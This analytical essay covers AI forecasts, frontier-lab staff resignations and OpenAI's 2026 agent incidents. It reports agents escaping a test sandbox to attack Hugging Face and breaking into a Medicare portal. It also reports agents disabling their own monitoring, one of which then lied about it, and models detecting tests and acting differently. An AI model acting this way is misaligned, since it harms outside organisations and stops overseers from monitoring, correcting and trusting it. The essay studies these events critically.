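The new forecast also rests on less evidence than its list of methods suggests. It extrapolates several trends, and most of the results fall between early 2027 and mid-2028, but much of the input was METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so the methods would tend to be wrong together. Outsiders can't check the main input well, either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

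Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The company attributed the unusually good score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. Then in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

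Google's October finding shows that a company can hand most of its coding to AI without its models improving any faster. This makes METR's guess about the cause of Anthropic's speed-up harder to accept without seeing the evidence. The finding does not refute the forecast, which is about whichever company gets there first.

Others who accepted METR's report revised their forecasts less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worried that some people were overreacting. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thought full automation of AI research was clearly closer than he had believed, but was less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. Experiments require computing power, and a shortage of it could still slow research later, however many AI researchers there were. The forecast for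 2027 is untested.

### What critics said about "AI 2027"

Many readers thought "AI 2027" was science fiction, and Collier told Kokotajlo that parts of it had struck her that way too. He replied that a reader in 2021 would have said the same about his earlier essay. Collier answered that at almost any moment in history, it would have been correct to predict that no Industrial Revolution was coming. Both points are reasonable, but neither establishes how likely the scenario is. Progress in 2025 ran at 65 percent of the pace "AI 2027" predicted. This partly answers the critics, since a fantasy would not normally come that close, but it tests only the least strange part of the scenario.

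In June 2025, a blogger called titotal raised a more technical objection in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One version of the AI 2027 timeline model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months, and the horizon becomes infinite. Such a model predicts an early date almost regardless of how capable AI is today.

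The critic was right about the model, but the authors have so far been right that the trend would speed up, from a doubling every seven months to one every 3.6 months. A faster trend does not necessarily reach infinity in finite time, however. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite number would be enough. They now prefer to start from how much AI speeds up programmers.

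### Pace and danger

Benchmark scores, revenue and time horizons can show that Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner understood how fast AI would improve, but not that it will escape human control. In the darker ending of "AI 2027", superhuman agents take over because their developers failed to align them. Equally capable models would have produced the same scores so far even if their developers had succeeded in aligning them.

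Kokotajlo's forecasts of harm have a shorter and worse record than his forecasts of technology. His biggest mistake in 2021 was to expect AI propaganda to fragment the internet. "AI 2027" erred the other way by predicting that public chatbots would no longer misbehave as badly as some had in 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, called itself MechaHitler. The AI Futures Project listed the incident as a possible counterexample because users had prompted only some of what Grok wrote.

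In a later comment on "What 2026 looks like", Kokotajlo said that his unfinished draft for 2027 had AI taking over, and argued that anyone who found the story plausible up to 2026 should have expected this. But a reader can accept the whole published story and still think that developers will keep control of what they build.

If AI automates its own development in 2027, people will have much less time to make it safe. Lifland and colleagues therefore called for a pause, or at least a substantial slowdown. Their argument also needs the premise that companies are "not on track" to align such a system. An accurate revenue forecast doesn't support that premise, which depends on how the models behave when researchers test them and when companies put them to work.

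## September 2026: Jacob Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who shared his estimate

Kokotajlo and his co-authors were not alone in wanting AI companies to slow down. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies, by Nolan's count, signed the open letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. According to Lichtenberg, they signed after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off system for testing. A person could want such tools to exist without wanting to use them yet, which may be why some of the companies' leaders also signed.

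An earlier personal warning had achieved little. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, wrote in his February 2026 resignation letter that "the world is in peril" from "interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. He also wrote that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", which could refer to skipped safety tests or to ordinary work pressure. Armageddon Prose's *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns* presents this as a complaint that Anthropic put competition ahead of safety, but the letter's quoted passages do not support so specific a reading. Some people mocked the letter, including a commenter quoted by PC Gamer who called the AI safety resignation letter "now a distinct literary genre".

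### What Coxon claimed

Jacob Coxon was 27 and had studied mathematics at Cambridge. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. His job was to make models more capable, while others worked on safety. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic partly because of Anthropic's reputation for taking safety more seriously, according to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*.

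He announced his resignation in seven posts on X on Tuesday, September 8. Nolan gives the day as Monday, but the Associated Press report in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) gives Tuesday, and the time stamps that Zeteo reproduces fit Tuesday afternoon in California.

The posts make three main claims about the companies:

- Many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".
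- People at Anthropic understand the stakes, but believe that nobody else will act responsibly and so "they must do it themselves, despite the risk".
- Entering the "endgame", the last stretch before superintelligence, is a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", meaning its office messaging system.

Coxon also wrote that trying to solve alignment in a hurry "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". He wanted the companies in the race to show that no slower route would work, whereas the usual argument for racing requires critics to show that one would.

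He did not think the race was unstoppable. He thought "warning shots" such as AI agents' attack on the company Hugging Face had made it more feasible for American companies to agree to slow down. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, and thought that doing so might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

He told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. He also said that models now recognise when somebody is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A model that recognises a test can behave well during it and differently elsewhere, so companies were racing while one of their main ways of checking for danger became less reliable. Axios reported that this combination made him quit.

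Coxon wrote in his posts that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The numerical probability of extinction came from one of his colleagues, not from his posts.

### Replies from inside the companies

Evan Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. He also wrote in his reply that Anthropic "is trying its best" but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to solve it.

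Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, while Coxon's presumably ends around 2030. If the risk built up evenly, 10 percent over ten years would mean a little over 4 percent by the end of 2030. That figure is consistent with Coxon's "could", and the risk would not build up evenly if AI improved as fast as both men feared. But Hubinger did not endorse the earlier date, and many people who quoted the two together missed the difference.

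Samuel Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He also pointed out that models from several developers had recently hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies without being asked.

Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, answered the charge that the warnings were marketing. He wrote that he would give up all his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1 percent better chance of survival. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone.

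OpenAI's staff were more guarded. Jason Wolfe did not know how likely literal extinction was, but he called the pace "frankly terrifying" and thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, called for "extreme caution". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes an essay in which he wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His position is close to Coxon's but gives the companies a little more time.

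Joe Benton, who supported Coxon, was no longer his colleague, although several reports described him as one. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he explains that he had left Anthropic about two weeks earlier and would soon join METR. He writes that many of his former colleagues there are "terrified by the risks of the systems they are building".

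The companies said much less. Anthropic told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets, according to paddo. Anthropic's statement does not address Coxon's complaint that no company's safeguards were good enough, since even the strongest in the industry could be inadequate.

The replies are strong evidence of what people at these companies believe but weaker evidence that the danger is real, because the people who replied had not formed their views independently. Hubinger, for example, had been Benton's manager. Employees who thought Coxon was exaggerating also had less reason to say so in public, since they would have been arguing with their own head of alignment science.

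### What the critics found

Some critics thought Coxon had not been at Anthropic long enough to judge it. Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026) includes a reply from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Coxon told Axios he had been there four months. paddo cites another report that he joined in July, which would mean he was there ten weeks at most. Any of these is a short time to learn how a company's leaders think, so his description of Anthropic would deserve little weight by itself. But Marks and Benton knew the company's safety work from the inside and described the same pressure to race.

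Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AGI himself, looked into Coxon's past. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), he argues that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who had joined the industry with his mind made up. He offers three main pieces of evidence:

- In 2021, before working on frontier models, Coxon held a fellowship at Newspeak House, a London institution for people who want to change how politics works.
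- In 2022 he reportedly received $20,159 from a foundation that is a major funder of effective altruism, a movement many of whose members consider AI an extinction risk.
- After resigning he told TIME that he hoped to do work like that of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project.

Goertzel admits that the exact sum is "online gossip", because the records of individual grants no longer seem to be public. He also accepts that Coxon has technical ability and that his fear seems sincere.

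If Goertzel is right about Coxon's past, Coxon's alarm is weaker evidence about what he saw at work, because he would probably have been alarmed anyway. That is a fair correction to the popular story of a programmer frightened by his own creation. But it doesn't show that Coxon took the jobs in order to stage a resignation. A person who fears AI might join an AI company to make it safer, and such a person would move, as Coxon did, to the company with the better reputation for safety. His past also doesn't affect the claims that Hubinger and Marks confirmed.

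Others suspected a coordinated campaign. Eighteen minutes before Coxon's first post, The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting him, and three accounts that discuss AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes, according to paddo. Coxon had evidently told people beforehand, as most people do when they want the public to notice an announcement.

In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall reports a more useful objection from security experts, who thought the incidents already on record called for tighter oversight, not panic. A break-in by an AI agent is a security failure that people can investigate and learn from, whether or not it is a step towards extinction. The experts disagreed with Coxon about how frightened to be, but he and Benton also wanted tighter oversight.

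### The argument for staying

Coxon, Marks and Benton all describe a similar line of reasoning among people who stay at frontier companies:

1. Superintelligent AI could kill everyone, and nobody yet knows how to align it.
2. If a careful company stopped, less careful ones would carry on.
3. Having a careful company among the leaders makes a good outcome more likely.
4. So the company should keep building, and its worried employees should stay.

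People on both sides of this argument accept the danger. Gary Marcus and others doubt it, but if they are right, fear of extinction is no reason to resign either.

If one company stopped alone, its competitors would very probably carry on. Anthropic cannot stop OpenAI, let alone a company in China, by closing its own laboratories. Coxon's answer was that companies could agree to slow down together instead of racing or stopping alone. Benton adds that the law is an obstacle, because competitors who made such an agreement could face antitrust claims. He thinks even holding progress at its current speed could be a win.

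Yoshua Bengio addressed the question in October 2026 in an open letter to other researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He notes that each American company believes it must reach self-improving AI before the others because only it would use the technology morally. They can't all be right. Each company that continues also gives the others their reason to continue, so the prediction that competitors will continue is partly self-fulfilling.

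Bengio compares the situation with 1946, when the United States offered to put nuclear weapons under international control. The plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. He tells the story as a warning, but it also supports the people who stay, because it shows that two sides can keep racing even when both see the danger clearly and have a proposal to consider.

Whether a careful company at the front lowers the risk depends on how it affects the speed of the race. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if a careless company reaches superintelligence first and 10 percent if a careful one does. A careful company with a one in three chance of winning would then reduce the overall risk to about 13.3 percent. But if its presence also made everybody hurry, and that added 2 percentage points to the risk whoever won, the overall risk would be about 15.3 percent,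 slightly higher than if the careful company had never existed.

Nobody knows the real numbers, and the effect on speed is especially hard to measure. Benton writes that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck, which suggests that the difference between careful and careless companies may be small. Bengio thinks safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of releasing the next model. But Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, so the company may still have been more careful than its competitors.

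Fortune (2026) reported in January that many leaders of the major companies had told Bengio they shared his concerns. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic still believed they had to stay at the frontier to do any good. That belief is reasonable for research that requires the newest models. It is a weaker reason to keep building better ones, because a company that always needs the next model for its research will never be able to stop.

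Whether a worried employee should stay can depend on the job, even if the company is right to continue. Coxon and Hubinger could both have chosen correctly from the same estimate of the danger. Coxon's work made models more capable, so someone in his job who thinks the race is too fast adds to it by staying. Hubinger's work is meant to make models safer, so someone in his job can hope to reduce the harm.

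*Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, asked whether it would have been better for everyone if Coxon had worked from within the company. That seems unlikely. He was a recent recruit outside the safety teams, and Anthropic could presumably hire another pretraining researcher. By resigning publicly, he got a response from Anthropic's chief executive on national television within five days.

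Bengio's appeal is harder to accept, because he was addressing people who put safety first, and they have the best reasons to stay. He grants that insiders have "access to vastly more information and resources than the public does" and says he does not mean to judge those who remain. He argues for leaving partly from his own past reluctance to believe that his work could do harm, which he suspects others share. He quotes what Coxon told TIME about colleagues who had "accepted that the whole race is happening" and focused on making their own work as safe as they could.

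If only a few safety researchers follow Bengio's advice, the companies will carry on with fewer people inside who object. OpenAI split up its superalignment team after Sutskever and Leike left, and their departure did not noticeably slow the company. If hundreds left together, a company would struggle to replace them and might have to delay its models. An employee deciding alone cannot know how many others will leave, and Bengio's letter includes no way to coordinate, such as a pledge that takes effect once enough people have signed.

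Bengio offers an alternative employer in LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. He reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. He therefore has an interest in persuading researchers to move, though not the financial interest a shareholder would have. LawZero also offers a way to keep working on the problem for people who fear that leaving a frontier company means giving up on it.

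Perhaps the best argument for staying is the effect of Hubinger's reply. A current head of alignment science who says there is no plan is harder to dismiss than a former employee who says the same. paddo argues that Coxon's posts spread so widely because people still at the companies confirmed them. Sharma's letter, which was too vague for colleagues to confirm much of it, got far less attention. But this argument defends staying only for people who speak up, and Zeteo asked the employees who replied to Coxon, "what took you all so long?"

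Benton compromised by leaving for an evaluator. He argued that an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing, and that outside checks would make political action more likely. METR's study of Anthropic that autumn showed the strength and limits of such checks, since its researchers saw internal data but could not publish most of the best evidence.

### The response in politics and from chief executives

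Within about two days of the resignation, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, Lichtenberg reports, and a Labour member of parliament proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

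It is hard to tell how much of this Coxon caused. Sanders was already drafting his bill, according to paddo. Americans had also turned against the industry for other reasons. Lichtenberg cites polls in which at least 71 percent opposed building a data centre near them and 77 percent worried about higher electricity prices. Politicians had more to gain from criticising AI companies in September 2026 than when Leike resigned in 2024, and they could already cite the July letter and the summer's break-ins.

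Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on September 12. He raised two of Coxon's concerns: AI that improves itself, "including at Anthropic", and the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In paddo's account, he proposed that Anthropic set its own pace and invite evaluators to watch. This would give outsiders more information but still let the company decide the pace, and Coxon objected to a private company making that decision at all.

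On September 23 Bengio told the UN Security Council that companies admit their products could be catastrophic but "offer no convincing technical solutions" and excuse this by saying they are in a race. He later wrote that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had given the Council speeches very similar to his. Altman had told the Council, "We have a choice in front of us," and Bengio replied in his open letter that the chief executives were not acting as if they believed they had a choice.

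OpenAI's behaviour around the time of the resignation supports Coxon. The company had paused some work after the Hugging Face attack, but on the day he posted, it told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra. A company can investigate one model's failures while it trains the next, but doing both is hard to describe as slowing down.

### Which of Coxon's claims can be tested

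| Claim | What would test it | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People building AI fear it could kill everyone | Statements from current staff | Borne out for many, including senior staff |
| Executives tone this down for the press | Their private messages, compared with their interviews | Untested |
| Many OpenAI staff have not absorbed the stakes | An anonymous survey of staff | Untested |
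| Anthropic feels locked in a race | Accounts from current and former staff | Borne out |
| Pressure to race will make companies cut corners | Incident reports and outside audits | Untested as a forecast about Anthropic |
| Pacing agreements between American companies have become more viable | A signed agreement that outsiders can check | Untested |

The table omits the claim that private companies should not make this decision alone, because that claim is a moral and political judgment. Evidence about the size of the risk is relevant to it, but someone could accept every fact Coxon stated and still want companies rather than governments to decide.

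Pachocki's and Wolfe's replies are slight evidence against what Coxon said about OpenAI. But he wrote that "many" of its staff had not absorbed the stakes, which could be true even if a few were worried. Staff who had never thought much about extinction would also have been the least likely to join the discussion. Coxon had worked at OpenAI far longer than at Anthropic, so his impression deserves some weight, though he had presumably seen some teams much more closely than others.

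His fear that companies will skip steps in overseeing their models can be tested soonest, but only if outsiders hear about the skipped steps. Benton wants companies to report near misses as well as incidents, because otherwise outsiders couldn't tell a company that skipped steps without causing an incident from one that skipped none.

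## October 2026: David Robinson's resignation and the record of OpenAI's incidents

Less than four weeks after Coxon left Anthropic, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, announced that he had resigned and said OpenAI was taking too little care.

OpenAI publishes these reports with its major models to describe the risks it found in them. Robinson oversaw the reports for 12 launches in three and a half years. He also helped draft the Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities OpenAI tests for and the safeguards it requires. On October 3 he explained his resignation in an Atlantic essay called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

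Robinson is not a programmer. In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026), Josh Marshall writes that Robinson joined OpenAI in 2023 sceptical of both the industry's promises and the predictions of doom, and came to think he could not dismiss the warnings of catastrophe. So, unlike Coxon as Goertzel described him, Robinson did not arrive with his mind made up. Marshall also suspected that Robinson had absorbed some of the company's assumptions. Robinson's opinion on how likely a catastrophe is adds little to that of a researcher like Hubinger. But his main complaint is about how OpenAI works, and he was in a good position to judge that because he had documented 12 launches.

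### The argument against trial and error

Robinson's argument goes roughly like this:

1. OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and strengthens the safeguards when it finds them.
2. A company that learns about faults this way will have failures from time to time, however good its staff are.
3. Failures do more harm as the systems become more capable.
4. Some future failure may be impossible to repair.
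5. AI companies therefore need the discipline of a nuclear plant or a busy airport, where layers of backup and slow planning stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

For the fourth step he cited Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the board of its foundation on September 9 and also sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. According to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay, Christiano had warned of a real risk that people would very soon lose control of AI, catastrophically and permanently.

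Robinson called his colleagues smart and hard-working and did not accuse them of bad faith, but he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. 新智元 reports that he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe, preventing reactor meltdowns or keeping a financial system stable. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). He wanted the companies to learn from those industries, and he wanted researchers to find a way to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching before anyone builds much stronger ones.

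By Robinson's account, people at OpenAI were too busy to consider major changes, so the pressure for safety had to come from outside. If he was right about that, it made sense to resign and publish. He apparently had not been planning his departure for long, since on September 10 he was still advertising for an editor to work on safety transparency. The company lost the person who explained its models' risks to the public, which will be harmful if his successor is less frank.

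Some readers doubted Robinson's motives. 凤凰网 quotes one who wanted anyone who resigns from an AI company over conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. Matias (2026), who knows Robinson, vouched for his judgment and wrote that people should take notice when he decides a problem is too deep to fix from inside. Share disclosures would be useful, but OpenAI's incidents can be checked without them and are better evidence than either opinion of Robinson.

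### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its method "iterative deployment". It releases a series of gradually stronger systems, watches how people use and misuse each one, and applies what it learns to the next. The company developed ChatGPT this way.

Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes OpenAI's reasoning. The company once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump, which it could practise for only by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. It says this is why it held back GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019. It now expects continuous improvement, and says the best way to make the next system safe is to "learn from the current system". In its view, releasing models gradually also gives society time to adapt.

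This is a good argument for many products. Millions of users will try things that no tester has thought of, and they will find faults that a company would miss if it kept its models in the laboratory until they seemed perfect. But the method works only if each system is similar enough to the last for the lessons to carry over, and if its failures are small enough to survive. Robinson denies, in his third and fourth steps, that the failures will be small enough.

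Others had criticised the policy before Robinson, including Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who accused the company in 2025 of rewriting its history. He thought its new account of safety favoured releasing a model unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, starting with the smallest version and looking for misuse along the way. So a company can learn from releases and still require evidence of safety before each one.

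OpenAI did not dispute Robinson's principle, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether the company follows it. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company was keeping its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. In September, Sam Altman had said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

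### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents got past the limits the company had set for them during testing and attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in any test. Robinson attributed the agents' escape to a mistake by OpenAI, but he treated the attack as typical of the industry. He asked readers to imagine similar agents working like a ransomware gang that never sleeps and locking hospitals out of their computers.

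OpenAI tightened its security after the attack, but by Robinson's account its defences soon failed again. This time a monitoring system raised an alarm, but nothing stopped the model automatically, and staff ended the training run two and a half hours later. An agent that issues one command every ten seconds could issue 900 in that time.

In June an OpenAI agent also broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the public didn't learn of it until much later. OpenAI took almost three months to report it, according to Stan (2026) in *Australian inquiry asks Altman and Amodei to testify*. The Australian government apparently learned of the intrusion from the company. OpenAI said there was no sign that patient records had been seen, and the country's cybersecurity agency was still investigating in late September. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister,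 called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI later disclosed that its models had also reached US government sites, including those of the Census Bureau and the financial markets regulator.

By October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Cases from those months that were first published in mid-October came out three and a half to five and a half months late, though the company published some cases earlier and may have told those affected before the public. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents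 by early October, so the number of published cases is a poor guide to how many organisations the agents may have affected.

On October 20 OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were too determined to finish their tasks, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Even if the agents meant no harm, weaker monitoring would make the company less likely to notice the next failure.

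These events support Robinson's claim that OpenAI's method produces periodic failures, though nobody at the company would have denied that. They partly support his claim that the failures are growing. In 2023 a chatbot could insult its user or give bad advice, whereas in 2026 agents broke into other organisations' computers. But most cases caused little known harm, and they don't show a steady rise during the year.

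The incidents might be concentrated in May and June because OpenAI's repairs worked, or because later cases had not yet been made public. If other incidents took as long to report as the Medicare one, a list published in mid-October would miss most of those after mid-July.

### Correction or repair

OpenAI can point to signs that it was correcting itself: it paused training, shelved a model, tightened its release requirements and published its own failures. Some of these count more strongly against Robinson's position than others.

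The pauses are weak evidence against Robinson's argument, which already assumes that OpenAI makes repairs after something goes wrong. The pause after the Hugging Face attack covered only some work, and OpenAI was training a stronger model by the end of August. The News International reported that OpenAI had stopped training its most advanced models by early October. A company that planned for such failures would have decided beforehand what would trigger a pause and what must change before work resumed. OpenAI may have had such rules, but a pause after an accident doesn't show that it did.

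The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence in OpenAI's favour. The company had planned to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI found these faults before release and accepted a delay that competitors could exploit, which a company that cared only about its next launch probably would not have done.

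OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Its engineers may have found and removed the cause of the faults, in which case the tests worked as they should. Or they may have mostly trained the model until it passed, so that it might have learned to behave well only during tests. The short gap between the two models is consistent with either explanation. Robinson doubted that existing tests could reveal what a model was really trying to do, and Coxon had said that models can often detect when they are being tested.

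Holding back a release also does nothing to prevent accidents that happen earlier. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during testing, and the run that staff stopped by hand was a training run. OpenAI argues for iterative deployment on the grounds that it learns from the public's use of finished models, but that argument does not justify running risky experiments with weak barriers. Robinson's criticism is stronger if it covers how OpenAI develops models as well as when it releases them. The company's promise to tighten security in its research systems suggests that it recognised the risk of accidents before release.

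In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote in November that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. That is more persuasive than a promise that requires no sacrifice. But outsiders would need to know which models the old requirements would have allowed to judge how much difference the new ones make.

OpenAI also deserves some credit for publishing the 19 cases, several of which might otherwise have stayed secret. Benton had asked for this kind of reporting. But the company was under pressure by then, because the Australian government had made the Medicare intrusion public and a Senate inquiry had asked Altman to testify. Continued reporting after the attention fades would be better evidence that the culture has changed.

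The record partly supports Robinson's claim about OpenAI's culture. The repeated escape after the company had tightened its security is stronger evidence for his claim than the total of 19 cases, because it suggests that a repair had fixed one gap without making the system safe. But the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that the culture was not uniformly careless.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

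AI failures are frequent and mostly small, and nuclear plants have many small failures too. Pumps break, valves stick and operators misread instruments. Engineers design a plant so that these faults don't add up to a meltdown.

Small failures can also be warnings of large ones. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators recovered with little harm. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there had not heard the lessons of the earlier event and misunderstood what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted.

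A series of minor AI incidents therefore offers only limited reassurance. If each of 19 incidents had independently carried a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through all of them without one would still be about 14 percent (0.9 to the 19th power). The real chance for an agent in a statistics portal was surely far below 10 percent, but that judgment comes from knowing what the agent could reach, not from the number of past incidents without a catastrophe. The next model may be able to reach more.

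The comparison is most useful where it suggests specific changes. A reactor's protection system can shut it down within seconds without waiting for an operator, while OpenAI's model kept running for two and a half hours after the alarm. American nuclear operators must report significant events to their regulator within hours, and OpenAI took almost three months to tell Australia. Automatic shutdown and prompt reporting would be worthwhile even if the chance of extinction were very small. Marshall similarly thought strict regulation made sense whether the danger came from AI itself or from reckless companies.

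Other parts of nuclear safety are harder to copy. Engineers understand reactor physics well enough to calculate what each barrier can withstand, but nobody can yet calculate what a large neural network will do in a new situation. A reactor also can't recognise an inspection or switch off its own alarms, whereas OpenAI's agents weakened the monitoring meant to catch their mistakes. More monitors would help only if the agents could not interfere with them. Robinson's demand for new science therefore matters as much as his demand for experienced safety engineers.

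Nuclear rules also make plants slow and expensive to build, and applying them to every chatbot update would delay useful products to prevent minor faults. OpenAI could keep learning from public use where the worst likely result is a bad answer. An agent that can break into other people's computers needs strong barriers before its first test, because the people it might harm have not agreed to take the risk.

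## October 2026: Three OpenAI safety researchers are dismissed

Two days before Robinson published his essay, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, over their handling of confidential information. They denied wrongdoing a week later in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026). Coxon and Robinson had accused their employers of taking too little care. In this case, OpenAI said that it agreed with the three researchers' recommendations but that they had broken its rules.

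Korbak studied whether people can follow a model's reasoning. He was also OpenAI's technical contact for METR when METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, which studies how models deceive their developers, and had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. According to the open letter, she also coined "pacing", the term for slowing AI development that the July petition adopted, and 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition.

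### What OpenAI alleged and how each researcher replied

OpenAI wrote on X on October 9 that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told NPR that each researcher had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

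OpenAI has not explained in public what each person did. The reasons below are the ones the researchers say it gave them.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow rules that the company was still writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked secrets | Senior people supported his work with other companies, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
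| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, she had asked for its removal, and she reported her mistake within minutes |

Korbak says that OpenAI gave him its reason only in conversation and did not specify what he had said to METR or when. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The three wrote that the investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time", whereas OpenAI calls its policies clear. These descriptions could both be accurate, since a company can have a clear general rule against sharing secrets and still not have decided what an invited investigator needs to know. Korbak's messages to METR and dated copies of the rules would show whether he broke a rule that existed at the time.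 METR declined to comment to NPR.

Balesni was working on commitments between companies not to make their models harder to monitor. Negotiating these commitments requires discussing how the companies design their models, which is what competitors most want to find out. He says he kept his managers informed and discussed the work with board members and top executives. Their support would not have authorised every document he sent, and OpenAI may have considered some details sensitive that he thought harmless. But if his managers knew what he was sharing and did not object, the company would have a weak case for dismissing him without a warning.

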